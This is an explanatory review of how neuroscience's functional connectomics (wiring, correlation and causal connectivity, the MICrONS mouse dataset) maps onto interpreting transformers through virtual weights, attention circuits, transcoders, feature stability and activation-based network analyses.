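# Functional connectomics and structure-function analysis for interpreting trained neural networks

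## Wiring, activity and three kinds of connectivity

Functional connectomics is the branch of neuroscience that maps the wiring of a piece of brain and records the activity of the same cells to study how the two are related. Anyone with a copy of an artificial neural network can read every connection strength and record every unit's activity on any input. It is therefore natural to study how what a unit does depends on its connections in these networks, as neuroscientists do in brains.

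AI safety is a practical motive too. Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024), in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, include neuroscience methods for interpretability (the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs) among the ways neuroscience might make AI safer, since people could use them to check that a system works as intended. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) see a problem common to both fields, which is how mechanisms spread over very many units produce complex behaviour.

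### The parts of a brain and of a transformer

A neuron is a cell that receives signals from other neurons, mostly on branching fibres called dendrites, and sends signals down a longer fibre called the axon. When incoming signals push the cell's voltage past a threshold, the neuron fires, sending a brief electrical pulse, or spike, along the axon.

A synapse is the junction where one neuron's axon passes its signal to another neuron, usually by releasing a chemical. Excitatory synapses make the receiving cell more likely to fire and inhibitory synapses make it less likely. Synapses also differ in strength, and learning changes them.

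A connectome is a complete map of the connections among the units of a network. Neuroscientists also use the word for coarse maps of the fibre bundles between regions of the human brain, but the maps relevant here show individual cells and synapses. The first such map of a whole nervous system, published in 1986, was of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons. Researchers made it by annotating printed electron-microscope images by hand.

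The units of an artificial network are much simpler. Each one multiplies its inputs by numbers, the weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function $f$ (one common choice replaces negative sums with zero). The result is the unit's activation:

$$a = f\Big(\sum_i w_i x_i + b\Big)$$

where the $x_i$ are the inputs, the $w_i$ the weights and $b$ a constant offset. Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, points out that this is a rough abstraction of what a real neuron does, and that its inventors took it from neurons in the first place. Training sets the weights. Once training ends they stay put, while the activations change with every input. The full set of weights is the network's connectome.

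Most current language models are transformers, which split text into short pieces (tokens) and keep a vector of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token's position. Each layer reads this vector $x$ and adds its result to it, so $x$ becomes $x + \text{layer}(x)$.

An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer works on one position at a time. Ignoring offsets, it computes $W_{\text{out}}\, f(W_{\text{in}}\, x)$. The weight matrix $W_{\text{in}}$ reads from the residual stream into a wide row of units, the nonlinearity $f$ acts on each unit separately, and $W_{\text{out}}$ writes the result back to the stream. People usually mean these units when they refer to a transformer's "neurons".

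An attention head moves information between positions. At position $i$ it computes $\sum_j A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$, where the weight matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ select what to carry over from position $j$ and where in the stream to put it. The number $A_{ij}$ sets how much position $i$ takes from position $j$. The head computes this number for each text by using two other weight matrices to compare the contents of the two positions. Some connections in a transformer therefore vary in strength with the input, and the weights specify how to compute those strengths but not their values.

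### What "connected" can mean

Two units can be connected in three different senses. Sporns (2007) describes all three in *Brain connectivity* and credits the distinction to a 1994 paper by the neuroscientist Karl Friston.

*Structural connectivity* is the physical wiring: which units are linked and how strongly. *Functional connectivity* is a statistical association between the activities of two units, such as a correlation. *Analysing connectivity with Granger causality and dynamic causal modelling* (Friston, Moran and Seth, 2013) stresses that finding functional connectivity does not imply any particular cause. *Effective connectivity* is the causal influence of one unit on another.

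A toy network shows how much the three kinds of connectivity can differ. Unit A feeds unit B with weight 2 and unit C with weight 3, and C feeds unit D with weight 1. There are no other links, and every unit passes on its weighted sum. Across a range of inputs, B and C are perfectly correlated because A drives both, so their functional connectivity is as high as it can be. Yet there is no wire between them, and forcing B to a new value does nothing to C. Raising A by 1 raises D by 3, although the weight from A to D is zero, because the influence travels through C. If D had a threshold, so that it stayed at zero until its input passed 10, the same change to A would leave D unchanged on many inputs, even though the weight from C to D would still be 1.

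The three kinds of connectivity also produce different kinds of matrix. According to Sporns, brain wiring gives a sparse, directed matrix, in which most pairs of cells or regions have no link and a link may run only one way. Functional connectivity gives a full, symmetric matrix, because the correlation of B with C is the same as the correlation of C with B. Effective connectivity gives a full, non-symmetric matrix. A transformer's weight matrices, by contrast with brain wiring, are usually dense, with almost no zero entries. Influence within one pass through a language model also runs only from earlier layers to later ones and never from a later token back to an earlier one, whereas coupling in the brain is largely reciprocal, as Friston and colleagues note.

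| Kind of connectivity | How neuroscientists get at it | Counterpart in a transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | tracing axons and synapses, or imaging fibre bundles | the weights |
| Functional | correlation or another measure of dependence between recordings | correlation between two units' activations over a set of texts |
| Effective | stimulation, analysis of timing, or a fitted causal model | an intervention: overwrite one unit's activation, rerun the network, see what changes |

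Researchers use the term "effective connectivity" in different ways. For Friston and colleagues, it always rests on an explicit model of causes. In their preferred method, dynamic causal modelling, the researcher writes equations for how hidden activity in one region drives activity in another, fits the coupling strengths to recorded data, and compares several such models to find the one that best accounts for the data without needless complexity. *Comparison of derivative-based and correlation-based methods to estimate effective connectivity* defines the term, for its own purposes, as the wiring plus a model of how each node behaves. Sporns also allows effective connectivity to be inferred by disturbing the system and observing the effect, or by using the fact that causes come before their effects.

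The best-known method based on timing is Granger causality, which counts X as a cause of Y if X's past improves a prediction of Y beyond what Y's own past and that of other recorded variables already give. Because this only tests prediction, Friston and colleagues classify it as a directed form of functional connectivity. In an artificial network, researchers don't have to infer one unit's influence on another from recordings, because they can change the first unit and observe the effect. From here on, effective connectivity therefore means influence that researchers estimate by intervening.

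The three kinds of connectivity also differ in how long they last. Sporns describes the physical wiring of a brain as fairly stable over seconds to minutes, while statistical patterns can shift within tens or hundreds of milliseconds. The contrast is sharper in a trained transformer, where the weights are fixed, but a correlation depends on which texts the researcher averages over, and the effect of an intervention can differ between prompts. Wiring limits what influence is possible but does not determine it. *Tractography-based priors for dynamic causal models* makes the same point about brains, where anatomy "constrains but does not determine" effective connectivity.

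### Making a functional connectomics dataset: MICrONS

In 1979 Francis Crick used "the exact wiring diagram for a cubic millimetre of brain tissue", together with the firing of all its neurons, as his example of an impossible request in neuroscience. In *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*, Bae, Baptiste and colleagues (2025) present what they call a first draft of what Crick described. Their dataset, named MICrONS after the programme that produced it (Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks), covers a 1.3 × 0.87 × 0.82 mm block of visual cortex from a single male mouse.

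A team at Baylor College of Medicine first recorded neural activity in the living mouse, using calcium imaging. The mouse carried a gene that makes its excitatory neurons produce a protein that glows more brightly as calcium rises inside the cell, which happens when a neuron fires. The team filmed the glow through a glass window in the skull with a two-photon microscope, which can pick out single cells some way below the surface. The mouse stood on a treadmill with its head held still and watched about 84 minutes of video per scan. Most of the video was ten-second clips from films, sports footage and computer-rendered scenes, and 20 minutes was artificial patterns for measuring basic properties such as a cell's preferred direction of motion. The team showed six of the clips ten times in every scan to check how reliably each cell repeated its response. Fourteen scans, taken over about a week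 at different places and depths, recorded the responses of an estimated 75,909 neurons.

The wiring data came later, from the same tissue. The Allen Institute cut the block into 27,972 slices, each nominally 40 nanometres thick. People watched the cutting machine in shifts around the clock for 12 days in case it began losing consecutive slices. Five automated electron microscopes then ran for about six months and produced two petabytes of images. At Princeton, neural networks aligned the images, traced each cell from slice to slice, and marked the synapses. The reconstruction contains more than 200,000 cells and 524 million synapses.

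Those are machine counts, and Bae and colleagues checked them against synapses that people had marked by hand. About 96% of the software's detections were real, and it found about 89% of the synapses. The automatic tracing did well on dendrites and worse on axons, which are thin and easy to lose. Human proofreaders had made over a million corrections by September 2024, but only 1,433 neurons had proofread axons, to varying degrees of completeness. The work is slow because an extensive axon needs between 100 and 1,000 edits, and a full-time proofreader makes 400 to 600 a week.

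The remaining step was to match each glowing blob in the film to a cell in the electron micrographs, so that the neurons' activity could be linked to their wiring. Experts picked out 2,934 landmarks visible in both sets of images (cell bodies, and blood vessels, mostly where they branch), and software used them to compute the warp that aligns one set with the other, with an average error of 3.8 micrometres. Guided by that warp, the experts matched 15,439 neurons by hand. Two automatic methods agreed with each other on matches for 29,620 neurons, and these matches had 89% agreement with the human ones.

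Bae and colleagues list 1,412 output synapses for one thoroughly proofread neuron in the upper layers of primary visual cortex. Of these, 1,053 lead to a target with one identifiable cell body, and nearly all the rest end on orphan fragments that the tracing never joined to a cell. For 365 of the 1,412, about a quarter, the target also has a matched activity recording. Accompanying studies used pairs like these to test whether neurons that respond alike tend to connect to each other, and found that they do, across layers and visual areas.

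### What researchers can measure in each

MICrONS is a remarkable achievement, but it is still an incomplete description of a working network. Electron micrographs show how large a synapse is, and the reconstruction gives the number of synapses between two cells, but neither measures how strongly one cell affects the other. Researchers use size or count as a proxy. The inhibitory neurons did not fluoresce, so the recordings contain nothing about their activity, and calcium signals are too slow and blurred to resolve single spikes. The microscope also did not record all 75,909 neurons at once. Two cells from different scans may have been responding on different days, with the mouse more alert on one than on the other.

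Intervention is even harder, because the mouse was long dead by the time its wiring was known. A researcher who finds a suggestive circuit in the map cannot go back and silence one of its cells. They can test the idea in another mouse, but the individual cells in its cortex will not match those in the first. Bae and colleagues contrast this with the fruit fly, where a cell type often consists of a few neurons with much the same function in every individual, so a connectome from one fly is useful for studying others.

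Artificial networks avoid nearly all of these gaps. Their weights are the connection strengths themselves, so no proxy is needed. A researcher can record every activation at once and repeat the same input any number of times. They can also delete a connection, run the network, and restore the connection before trying the next one. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) lists the advantages as arbitrary counterfactual experiments, fast iteration and complete observability, with measurement as precise as the computer's arithmetic. Lindsay adds that this goes beyond what experimenters can do with even the simplest animals, including *C. elegans*, and that researchers can also interfere with a network during training to see how its development changes.

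Access and scale still limit this work. Only people who have the weights can do it, which for many leading commercial models means the company that made them. The largest networks have hundreds of billions of weights, and although researchers can record activity on any input, there are far too many inputs to record them all. These limits matter little for a small open network, where the wiring diagram is perfect, the recordings have no noise, and researchers can run any experiment.

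A network can be hard to understand even when its wiring is fully known. He and colleagues cite the worm as a case where a full map of neurons and connections was not enough to explain how the nervous system produces the animal's behaviour. Neuroscientists could blame missing data, such as unknown synaptic strengths, chemical signals outside the wiring, and cells that nobody had recorded. Lindsay observes that artificial networks don't have this problem, yet a satisfying explanation can still fail to appear.

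## Choosing the units and computing the wiring between them

A neuroscientist mapping a piece of cortex can use cells as the nodes, because the tissue is already divided into them. Researchers can divide a transformer into units in several ways, and the wiring diagram depends on which they choose. The architecture provides MLP neurons and attention heads. Researchers can also train a second network to find units called features, and some split the weight matrices into small pieces and use those as units.

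The coordinates of the residual stream make poor units because they are arbitrary. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that rotating the stream, and rotating every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match, leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. MLP neurons are different, because the nonlinearity acts on each one separately and a rotation would change the result.

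### Neurons, heads and features

Neurons are already present in the model, and the weights between them are known exactly. But many neurons in language models are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many of them. Suppose one neuron responds to legal citations and to Polish surnames, and a strong weight connects it to another that responds to sports and to closing brackets. The weight could serve any of four pairings, and the wiring diagram doesn't show which. Elhage and colleagues made little progress with neurons, except for some about 5% of the way through the model, which often responded to clusters of short phrases with similar meanings.

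Attention heads also come with the trained model, and there are far fewer of them than neurons. The small models in that work typically had 12 heads per layer and a 768-dimensional stream. An MLP layer of the usual width for that stream would have 3,072 neurons. But Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) object in *Circuit Tracing* that components as large as heads play many unrelated roles across different texts. A head also reads and writes many directions, often 64, so the link between two heads is a matrix rather than a single number. Elhage and colleagues reduced each matrix to one number, its overall size. They later found that a software bug had distorted those numbers, and that the heads in their two-layer model were more connected than they had reported.

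A feature is a direction in activation space that tends to respond to one recognisable thing. The standard tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild each activation vector as a weighted sum of only a few vectors from a large dictionary.

Features are usually easier to interpret than neurons, but learning them takes a lot of compute. Ameisen and colleagues use a related tool, the transcoder, which learns to imitate MLP layers. They estimate that training their version would take about 210 hours on an H100 (a data-centre graphics processor) for a model with 2 billion parameters, and 3,844 hours for one with 9 billion. Transcoders also only approximate the original model. When they replaced the MLP layers of an 18-layer research model with their largest set of 10 million features, the most likely next token matched the original's on half of the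 test prompts. The weights between features are also exact, but they describe this substitute network rather than the original model.

### Virtual weights

Two units in different layers of a transformer usually have no dedicated weight connecting them. They interact through the residual stream, so researchers have to compute the strength of the connection.

Take a unit $s$ in an earlier layer. When its activation is $a_s$, it adds $a_s d_s$ to the stream, where $d_s$ is the vector that it writes (for a neuron, its column of $W_{\text{out}}$). A later unit $t$ takes the dot product of the stream with a vector $e_t$, which is the vector that it reads (for a neuron, its row of $W_{\text{in}}$). Since layers only ever add to the stream, its contents are everything else plus $a_s d_s$, and the input to $t$ is

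$$e_t \cdot (x_{\text{rest}} + a_s d_s) = e_t \cdot x_{\text{rest}} + a_s\,(e_t \cdot d_s)$$

The direct contribution of $s$ is therefore its activation, which changes with the text, times a number that never changes. Elhage and colleagues call this kind of number a virtual weight:

$$V_{s \to t} = e_t \cdot d_s$$

If $s$ writes (2, 1) and $t$ reads (1, −1), the virtual weight is 2 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 1. An activation of 3 in $s$ then adds 3 to the input of $t$. If $t$ read (1, −2) instead, the virtual weight would be 0, and $s$ would have no direct effect on $t$ however active $s$ was.

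For two whole MLP layers, the virtual weights are the entries of the matrix product of the later layer's $W_{\text{in}}$ and the earlier layer's $W_{\text{out}}$. Rotating the residual stream leaves every dot product unchanged, so virtual weights don't depend on the arbitrary choice of coordinates. The calculation is also the same however far apart the layers are, whether they are neighbours or layers 2 and 30.

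A virtual weight covers only the direct path, though. Units in between can pass the influence on, amplify it or cancel it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints of cancellation in neurons whose output vector points almost opposite to their input vector. These neurons may clear old information from the stream.

Two layers with 16,384 features each have about 268 million virtual weights between them, roughly half the number of synapses in the whole MICrONS reconstruction. Twenty such layers form 190 pairs, with 51 billion virtual weights in total. Very few of these weights will be exactly zero, because that many vectors cannot all be perpendicular in a residual stream with far fewer dimensions. Many of the nonzero weights have no useful effect on the model's computation.

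### What an attention head copies, and from where

Attention heads add a second kind of path, from one position in the text to another. Elhage and colleagues showed that each head's four weight matrices act only as two products. They call $W_O W_V$, which selects what the head copies and where it puts it, the OV circuit. The product $W_Q^{\top} W_K$ is the QK circuit, which determines where the head looks:

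$$A_{ij} = \text{softmax}_j\big(x_i^{\top}\, W_Q^{\top} W_K\, x_j\big)$$

The QK circuit scores every earlier position $j$ against the current position $i$, and softmax turns those scores into the attention pattern, a set of positive numbers that add up to 1.

In a model with one attention layer and no MLPs, researchers can multiply out each head's QK and OV circuits into matrices that connect tokens to tokens. The expanded QK matrix shows how strongly each token attends to each earlier one, and the expanded OV matrix shows how much attending to a token raises or lowers the score of every possible next token. Elhage and colleagues inspected these matrices and judged that 10 of the 12 heads in one such model were mostly copying, meaning they raised the chance that an earlier token would appear again.

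Elhage and colleagues also found a systematic error. If a single head makes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely, it must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. The QK matrix pairs "keep" with "in" or "at", and the OV matrix pairs "keep" with "mind" or "bay", but no single matrix relates all three words. The wiring alone explains this mistake in the model's behaviour. Even so, with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, one expanded OV matrix has around 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues compare this kind of understanding to having the weights of a giant linear regression, where the algorithm is clear but there are too many weights for a person to hold in their head.

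Virtual weights can run through heads too. If $s$ is active at position $j$ and $t$ reads at position $i$, the contribution through one head is

$$a_s\, A_{ij}\,\big(e_t \cdot W_O W_V\, d_s\big)$$

Suppose the head's OV circuit swaps the two coordinates. It turns the (2, 1) that $s$ writes into (1, 2), and a unit that reads (1, −1) gets 1 − 2 = −1. The two units therefore have a virtual weight of 1 at the same position and −1 through this head. The contribution through the head depends on the text because the attention does. With $a_s$ = 3, the contribution is −2.7 where the attention is 0.9 and −0.03 where the attention is 0.01.

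Normalisation also makes the effect of a path depend on the input. Before each layer reads the stream, the model rescales the vector. In the common version, layer normalisation, it subtracts the vector's average, divides by its spread, and applies learned weights. Elhage and colleagues show that researchers can fold every step except the division into the neighbouring weight matrices, because the spread differs from vector to vector. A contribution of 3 becomes 1.5 if the spread is 2, and 0.5 if it is 6. The division scales everything a unit reads at that position by the same factor, so the relative sizes of the contributions stay the same, but paths that go through different layers are hard to compare.

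A common workaround for both problems is to run the model on one text, record the attention patterns and the spreads, and hold them fixed. Every path that avoids an MLP layer is then linear. But fixing the patterns leaves out why a head attended to a particular word. Ameisen and colleagues show this with a text that mentions Aunt Sally and later ends with "Aunt". Their method traces the model's prediction of "Sally" to the earlier "Sally", but doesn't show that the head attended to that word because "Aunt" came before it. To explain that, researchers have to trace paths into the QK circuit, where pairs of units matter together and there are far more possible connections.

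### How a transcoder makes MLP paths readable

Paths through an MLP layer are harder to compute, because holding the attention pattern fixed doesn't remove the layer's nonlinearity. Suppose a researcher has one sparse autoencoder for the layer's input vectors and another for its output vectors. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) explains that an input feature may influence an output feature through a huge number of neurons. The researcher can measure that influence on one text and find that a feature for Polish surnames switches on an output feature. But they can't tell from this whether English surnames would also switch it on, or whether Polish surnames would fail to on another text.

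Their solution was to replace the layer. The idea of a transcoder was already around, but Dunefsky and colleagues were the first to develop it into a method for tracing circuits. Their transcoder takes the MLP layer's input $x$ and learns to produce the layer's output, using a much wider row of units:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\, x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \text{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

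ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises $\lVert \text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x) \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$, which penalises both errors in the output and activity in the units, so that few units are active at once. Each unit is a feature, which reads its row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ (its encoder vector) and writes its column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ (its decoder vector). At a single position, the direct contribution of feature $i$ to feature $k$ in a later layer's transcoder is

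$$z_i(x)\,\big(d_i \cdot e_k\big)$$

Unlike the dot product, the activation $z_i(x)$ depends on the text. For the vectors (2, 1) and (1, −1) from the earlier example, the dot product is 1 on every text, while the activation might be 3 on one text and 0 on most others.

This is the same virtual weight as before, and the formula also holds for ordinary neurons. With a transcoder, however, the units at both ends are easier to interpret, and few are active at a time. In the largest version that Ameisen and colleagues trained for their 18-layer model, an average of about 88 of the 10 million features were active per token.

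Researchers can sometimes work out what a feature does from its weights alone. Dunefsky and colleagues multiplied one encoder vector from a GPT-2 transcoder by the model's token embeddings to see which tokens would activate the feature most directly. The top five were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which suggests a feature for surnames, mainly Polish ones. To check that transcoder features are as readable as those from sparse autoencoders, they looked at 50 random features of each kind without knowing which was which. They found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the sparse autoencoder features.

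Ameisen and colleagues extended the design with cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature reads at one layer and can write to the output of every later MLP layer. The virtual weight between two features is the dot product of the later feature's encoder vector with the sum of the earlier feature's decoder vectors for the layers in between. They describe using the full set of these weights to estimate a "connectome" of the substitute network, but they found most of the connections difficult to understand.

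Switching from ordinary to cross-layer transcoders also changes the shape of the diagram. On a prompt asking for Copenhagen's country by analogy with Zagreb, ordinary transcoders gave a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. Cross-layer transcoders collapsed the chain into features in the first layer. The result is easier to read, but Ameisen and colleagues warn that it may hide steps the original model takes.

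### Features that change between training runs

If features were the network's true parts, training a sparse autoencoder twice should give the same features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this on an MLP layer of Pythia 160M, a small open language model. They trained two autoencoders on the same data in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They paired the features one to one and counted a pair as shared if both the encoder vectors and the decoder vectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (1 means the vectors point the same way, and 0 means they are perpendicular). Only 42% of the features were shared. For a larger autoencoder for Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

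Many of the unshared features had clear interpretations. Even with nine training runs, about 35% of the features in a given run appeared in none of the others. Larger dictionaries overlapped less, and longer training increased the overlap. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way of dividing up activation space, rather than a list of the features the model actually uses.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report less discouraging results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 autoencoders, each with 16,384 features, on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but most features reappeared in nearly every run and a smaller group in almost none. The 75% is not directly comparable with the 42% because they used a different model, a smaller dictionary and a looser criterion that compared only decoder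 vectors.

Removing the unstable features also damaged the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many to make up for how rarely the unstable features are active. Taken together, the unstable features from one run covered much the same region of activation space as those from another. The runs may differ only in which axes they use for that region, just as many different pairs of axes can describe the same plane.

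This affects the wiring because every virtual weight is a dot product of feature vectors. Retraining the dictionary therefore produces a different wiring diagram of the same network. If Gerasimov and colleagues are right, the connections between whole regions should be much the same in the old and new diagrams, but a connection between two unstable features may exist in only one.

### Transcoder features that match single neurons

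The case for using features rather than neurons has become less clear. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, compared the features of 13 openly available transcoders with the neurons of the layers they imitate, in Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. Many features were close copies of a single neuron, with a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 for both the vector they read and the vector they write.

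These neuron-like features are usually a minority of the dictionary, but they are active far more often than the rest. In the late layers of the Gemma 3 models, their share of all feature activity rose from 58% in the smallest model to 83% in the largest. They were rare in early layers.

Neuron-like features also account for much of what is stable between training runs. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders of several sizes on one layer of Gemma 3 4B. With 32,000 features, about 9,800 recurred in the second run, and 7,600 of those were neuron-like. With a million features, only 22,000 recurred, and slightly under half of those were neuron-like. This comparison counts each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate units, which gives the layer 20,480 units.

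Another test was whether a transcoder responds to small changes in its input as the real layer does. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the two Jacobians, the matrices of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. The similarity was only about 0.3 for the whole transcoder. It was just as high with the neuron-like features alone, but only about 0.05 with all the other features. In one of the two training set-ups, the weights of many of those other features had barely changed from their random starting values, so some of the instability may come from how people train transcoders.

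Ameisen and colleagues kept only the strongly active neurons in the MLP layers, set the rest to zero, and found that transcoders were a clearly better substitute for the layers. Shabalin and Piotrowski reproduced this result, then added one trained linear map to correct the output of the neurons that were kept. The corrected neurons matched the original model's predictions better than transcoders did, but still reproduced the layer's output less accurately. They were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features at strong activations, but harder at weaker ones.

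Transcoders still find things that single neurons don't. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, Shabalin and Piotrowski picked the transcoder feature and the neuron that best detected it, then looked at the text that activated each most. The phrase appeared in that text for 76% of the transcoder features and almost none of the neurons. When Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red", three polysemantic neurons were active in one layer, and the transcoder combined neurons into features that responded only to red. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure how far the model itself represents such features.

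Their main results come from models that use every neuron on every token. Many newer models are mixtures of experts, which have many more neurons and use only some of them on each token. In one of these, Gemma 4 26B, single neurons matched the two-word phrases 20% of the time.

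## Measuring activity and causal influence

Researchers can compute virtual weights without running the model. Measuring functional or effective connectivity requires running it, so the results also depend on the texts researchers choose and, for effective connectivity, on the change they make.

### Correlating activations

To measure functional connectivity, a researcher picks a set of texts, runs the model on them, and records the activation of every chosen unit at every token. The recordings form a table with one row per token and one column per unit. The researcher then computes how closely each pair of columns is associated, usually with the Pearson correlation:

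$$r_{st} = \frac{\sum_n (a_s^{(n)} - \bar a_s)(a_t^{(n)} - \bar a_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_n (a_s^{(n)} - \bar a_s)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_n (a_t^{(n)} - \bar a_t)^2}}$$

Here $a_s^{(n)}$ is the activation of unit $s$ at token $n$, and $\bar a_s$ is its average over all tokens. The correlation is 1 if one activation is an increasing linear function of the other, and −1 if it is a decreasing linear function. A common variant, the Spearman correlation, applies the formula to ranks, so any increasing relation gives 1 even if it is curved. The smallest GPT-2 model has 36,864 MLP neurons, so about 679 million pairs. Researchers can compute graph statistics on the matrix of correlations or use it to reweight virtual weights, although its entries are not connections.

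In the earlier toy network, A feeds B with weight 2 and C with weight 3. B and C are perfectly correlated, but ablating B (fixing its activation at zero) leaves C unchanged.

The correlation can also change while the wiring stays the same. Suppose C also receives input from a unit E with weight 6. On texts where E is 0, B and C still have a correlation of 1. On another set of texts, E is 3, 2 and 1 while A is 1, 2 and 3. B is then 2, 4 and 6, C is 21, 18 and 15, and the correlation between B and C is −1.

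Neuroscientists can partly avoid this problem by showing an animal the same stimulus many times and correlating the differences in neural activity between repeats, which depend less on the stimulus and more on the circuit. A trained network normally produces identical activations each time it receives the same input, so there are no differences to correlate.

### Inferring wiring from activity

Because recordings are easier to obtain than connectomes, neuroscientists have long tried to infer wiring from activity. Their statistical methods are designed to explain away correlations that come from shared input. If neuron A accounts for all of the correlation between neurons B and C, a good method should rule out a link between B and C.

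Das and Fiete (2020), in *Systematic errors in connectivity inferred from activity in strongly recurrent networks*, tested such methods on simulated circuits whose wiring they knew. According to Medical Xpress's *Study reveals that methods to infer the connectivity of neural circuits* (2020), they arranged the neurons in a ring, gave each the same pattern of connections to the others, and scaled the strength of all the connections by a single number. With weak connections, the network operated like a sensory circuit, and with strong ones, like a memory circuit.

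Das and Fiete found that when connections were strong, even sophisticated methods inferred links between neurons that were highly correlated but unconnected. This bias remained even with unlimited recordings from every cell. They attribute it to a mismatch between how the circuit behaves and the statistical model each method fits, and they consider some mismatch inevitable outside a simulation.

An earlier simulation, in *A Bayesian approach for inferring neuronal connectivity from calcium fluorescent imaging data* (2011), showed a related problem. When a few "command" neurons strongly drove all the others, the cells fired together so often that the recordings contained too few distinct patterns, and even the estimates of weak connections were wrong. By contrast, *Reconstruction of recurrent synaptic connectivity of thousands of neurons* reports recovering the wiring of a simulated random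 network of 1,000 neurons under ideal conditions, with fewer than 1% of connections misclassified. Inference can therefore work when activity is varied and the statistical model fits, but a neuroscientist who has only recordings may not know whether the model fits.

Das and Fiete suggest recording while a simple suppressive input pushes the circuit far from its usual state. They think that with enough such data, even plain correlations could give better estimates than sophisticated methods applied to ordinary activity.

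Researchers can make the same mistake with an artificial network if they treat a graph of correlated units as a circuit.

### Component analysis borrowed from fMRI

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen across the brain as an indirect sign of neural activity. Neuroscientists often analyse the recordings with independent component analysis (ICA), which groups regions that are active together instead of listing pairwise correlations. It treats the recorded signals $X$ as mixtures of a smaller number of hidden signals $S$:

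$$X = AS$$

The algorithm searches for hidden signals that are as statistically independent as possible. The entries of the mixing matrix $A$ measure how strongly each hidden signal appears in each recorded one. For each hidden signal, neuroscientists drop the small entries and call the remaining regions a functional network.

In *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) applied ICA to GPT-2, Qwen2.5-3B and ChatGLM3-6B. They count each coordinate of an MLP layer's output as a "neuron", which gives 9,216 in GPT-2, and don't use the layer's more numerous hidden units. Elhage and colleagues' rotation argument applies to these output coordinates, so the choice of units is partly arbitrary.

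Researchers extracted ten template networks from a pool of news, encyclopedia, mathematics and code samples, then ran ICA separately on new samples and counted how often the templates reappeared. Two networks counted as similar if the units they shared made up more than 20% of the distinct units across both. In Qwen2.5-3B, one template appeared between 55 and 73 times in each kind of text, while another appeared 64 times in code and never in the other three.

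The counts total 2,716 matches in GPT-2, 648 in Qwen2.5-3B and only 19 in ChatGLM3-6B. Liu and colleagues suggest that larger models divide their functions more finely, so ten components from a short text are too few to capture them. That may be right, but the counts would also fall if the networks were less stable in the larger models.

A GPT-2 model fine-tuned to sort news articles by topic was 86% accurate. Masking ten networks by setting their units to zero reduced its accuracy to 56%, even though they contained less than 2% of all units. Masking a random 15% of units left it at 85%. The networks differed in importance. Masking one with 36 units reduced accuracy to 57%, while masking another with 37 units hardly changed it.

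This comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because the masked units and the random ones probably differ in how much their output varies. Highly variable units tend to get large entries in the mixing matrix, so ICA tends to pick them out, whereas a random sample consists mostly of less variable units. Masking equally variable units from outside the networks would have been a stricter test. In the other two models, masking reduced accuracy on most tasks to nearly zero, well below chance, because the models could no longer produce coherent answers. This shows that the masked units matter, but not that each network has its own function.

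In *FNF*, the same group (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) used these networks to test whether one model derives from another, which could help developers show that someone had copied their weights. The test doesn't require knowing what the networks do. The group ran both models on ten passages of Wikipedia text and extracted 64 networks from each model. For each network, they averaged the activity of its units at each token to get a curve over the passage. They then computed the Spearman correlation between every curve from one model and every curve from the other, and took the highest average correlation as the score.

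Llama 2 7B Chat scored 0.92 against Code Llama, which shares its base model but was trained on a further 500 billion tokens. It scored only 0.30 and 0.21 against two models with the same architecture that other developers had trained from scratch. Shuffling the order of a model's units hardly affected the score, although it makes a direct comparison of the weights fail. The gap between related and unrelated models is narrower when the models differ in size. Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.46 against its 1.5-billion-parameter version and 0.38 against the unrelated Llama 3 8B. A rival method based on whole activation vectors wrongly scored the unrelated model higher, at 0.79 compared with 0.68 for the smaller Qwen model.

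The score is the highest from 4,096 pairings, so even unrelated models usually get a positive one. Liu and colleagues therefore look for a match that holds across most of the passages. Such a match is evidence of shared ancestry, but it doesn't explain how either model computes its output.

### Feature co-activation networks

In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) correlated features and then intervened on the groups they found. They worked mainly with Gemma 2 2B, using a ready-made sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features for each layer. A typical prompt gave the capitals of three countries and asked for the capital of a fourth.

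For each prompt, researchers in one study kept any feature that was among the five most active in its layer at some token. They linked two features in neighbouring layers if their activations correlated above 0.9 across the prompt's tokens. They then removed features that are active on more than 1% of tokens in a large corpus, because such features tend to be too general to interpret. They treated each group of features that was still linked as a component.

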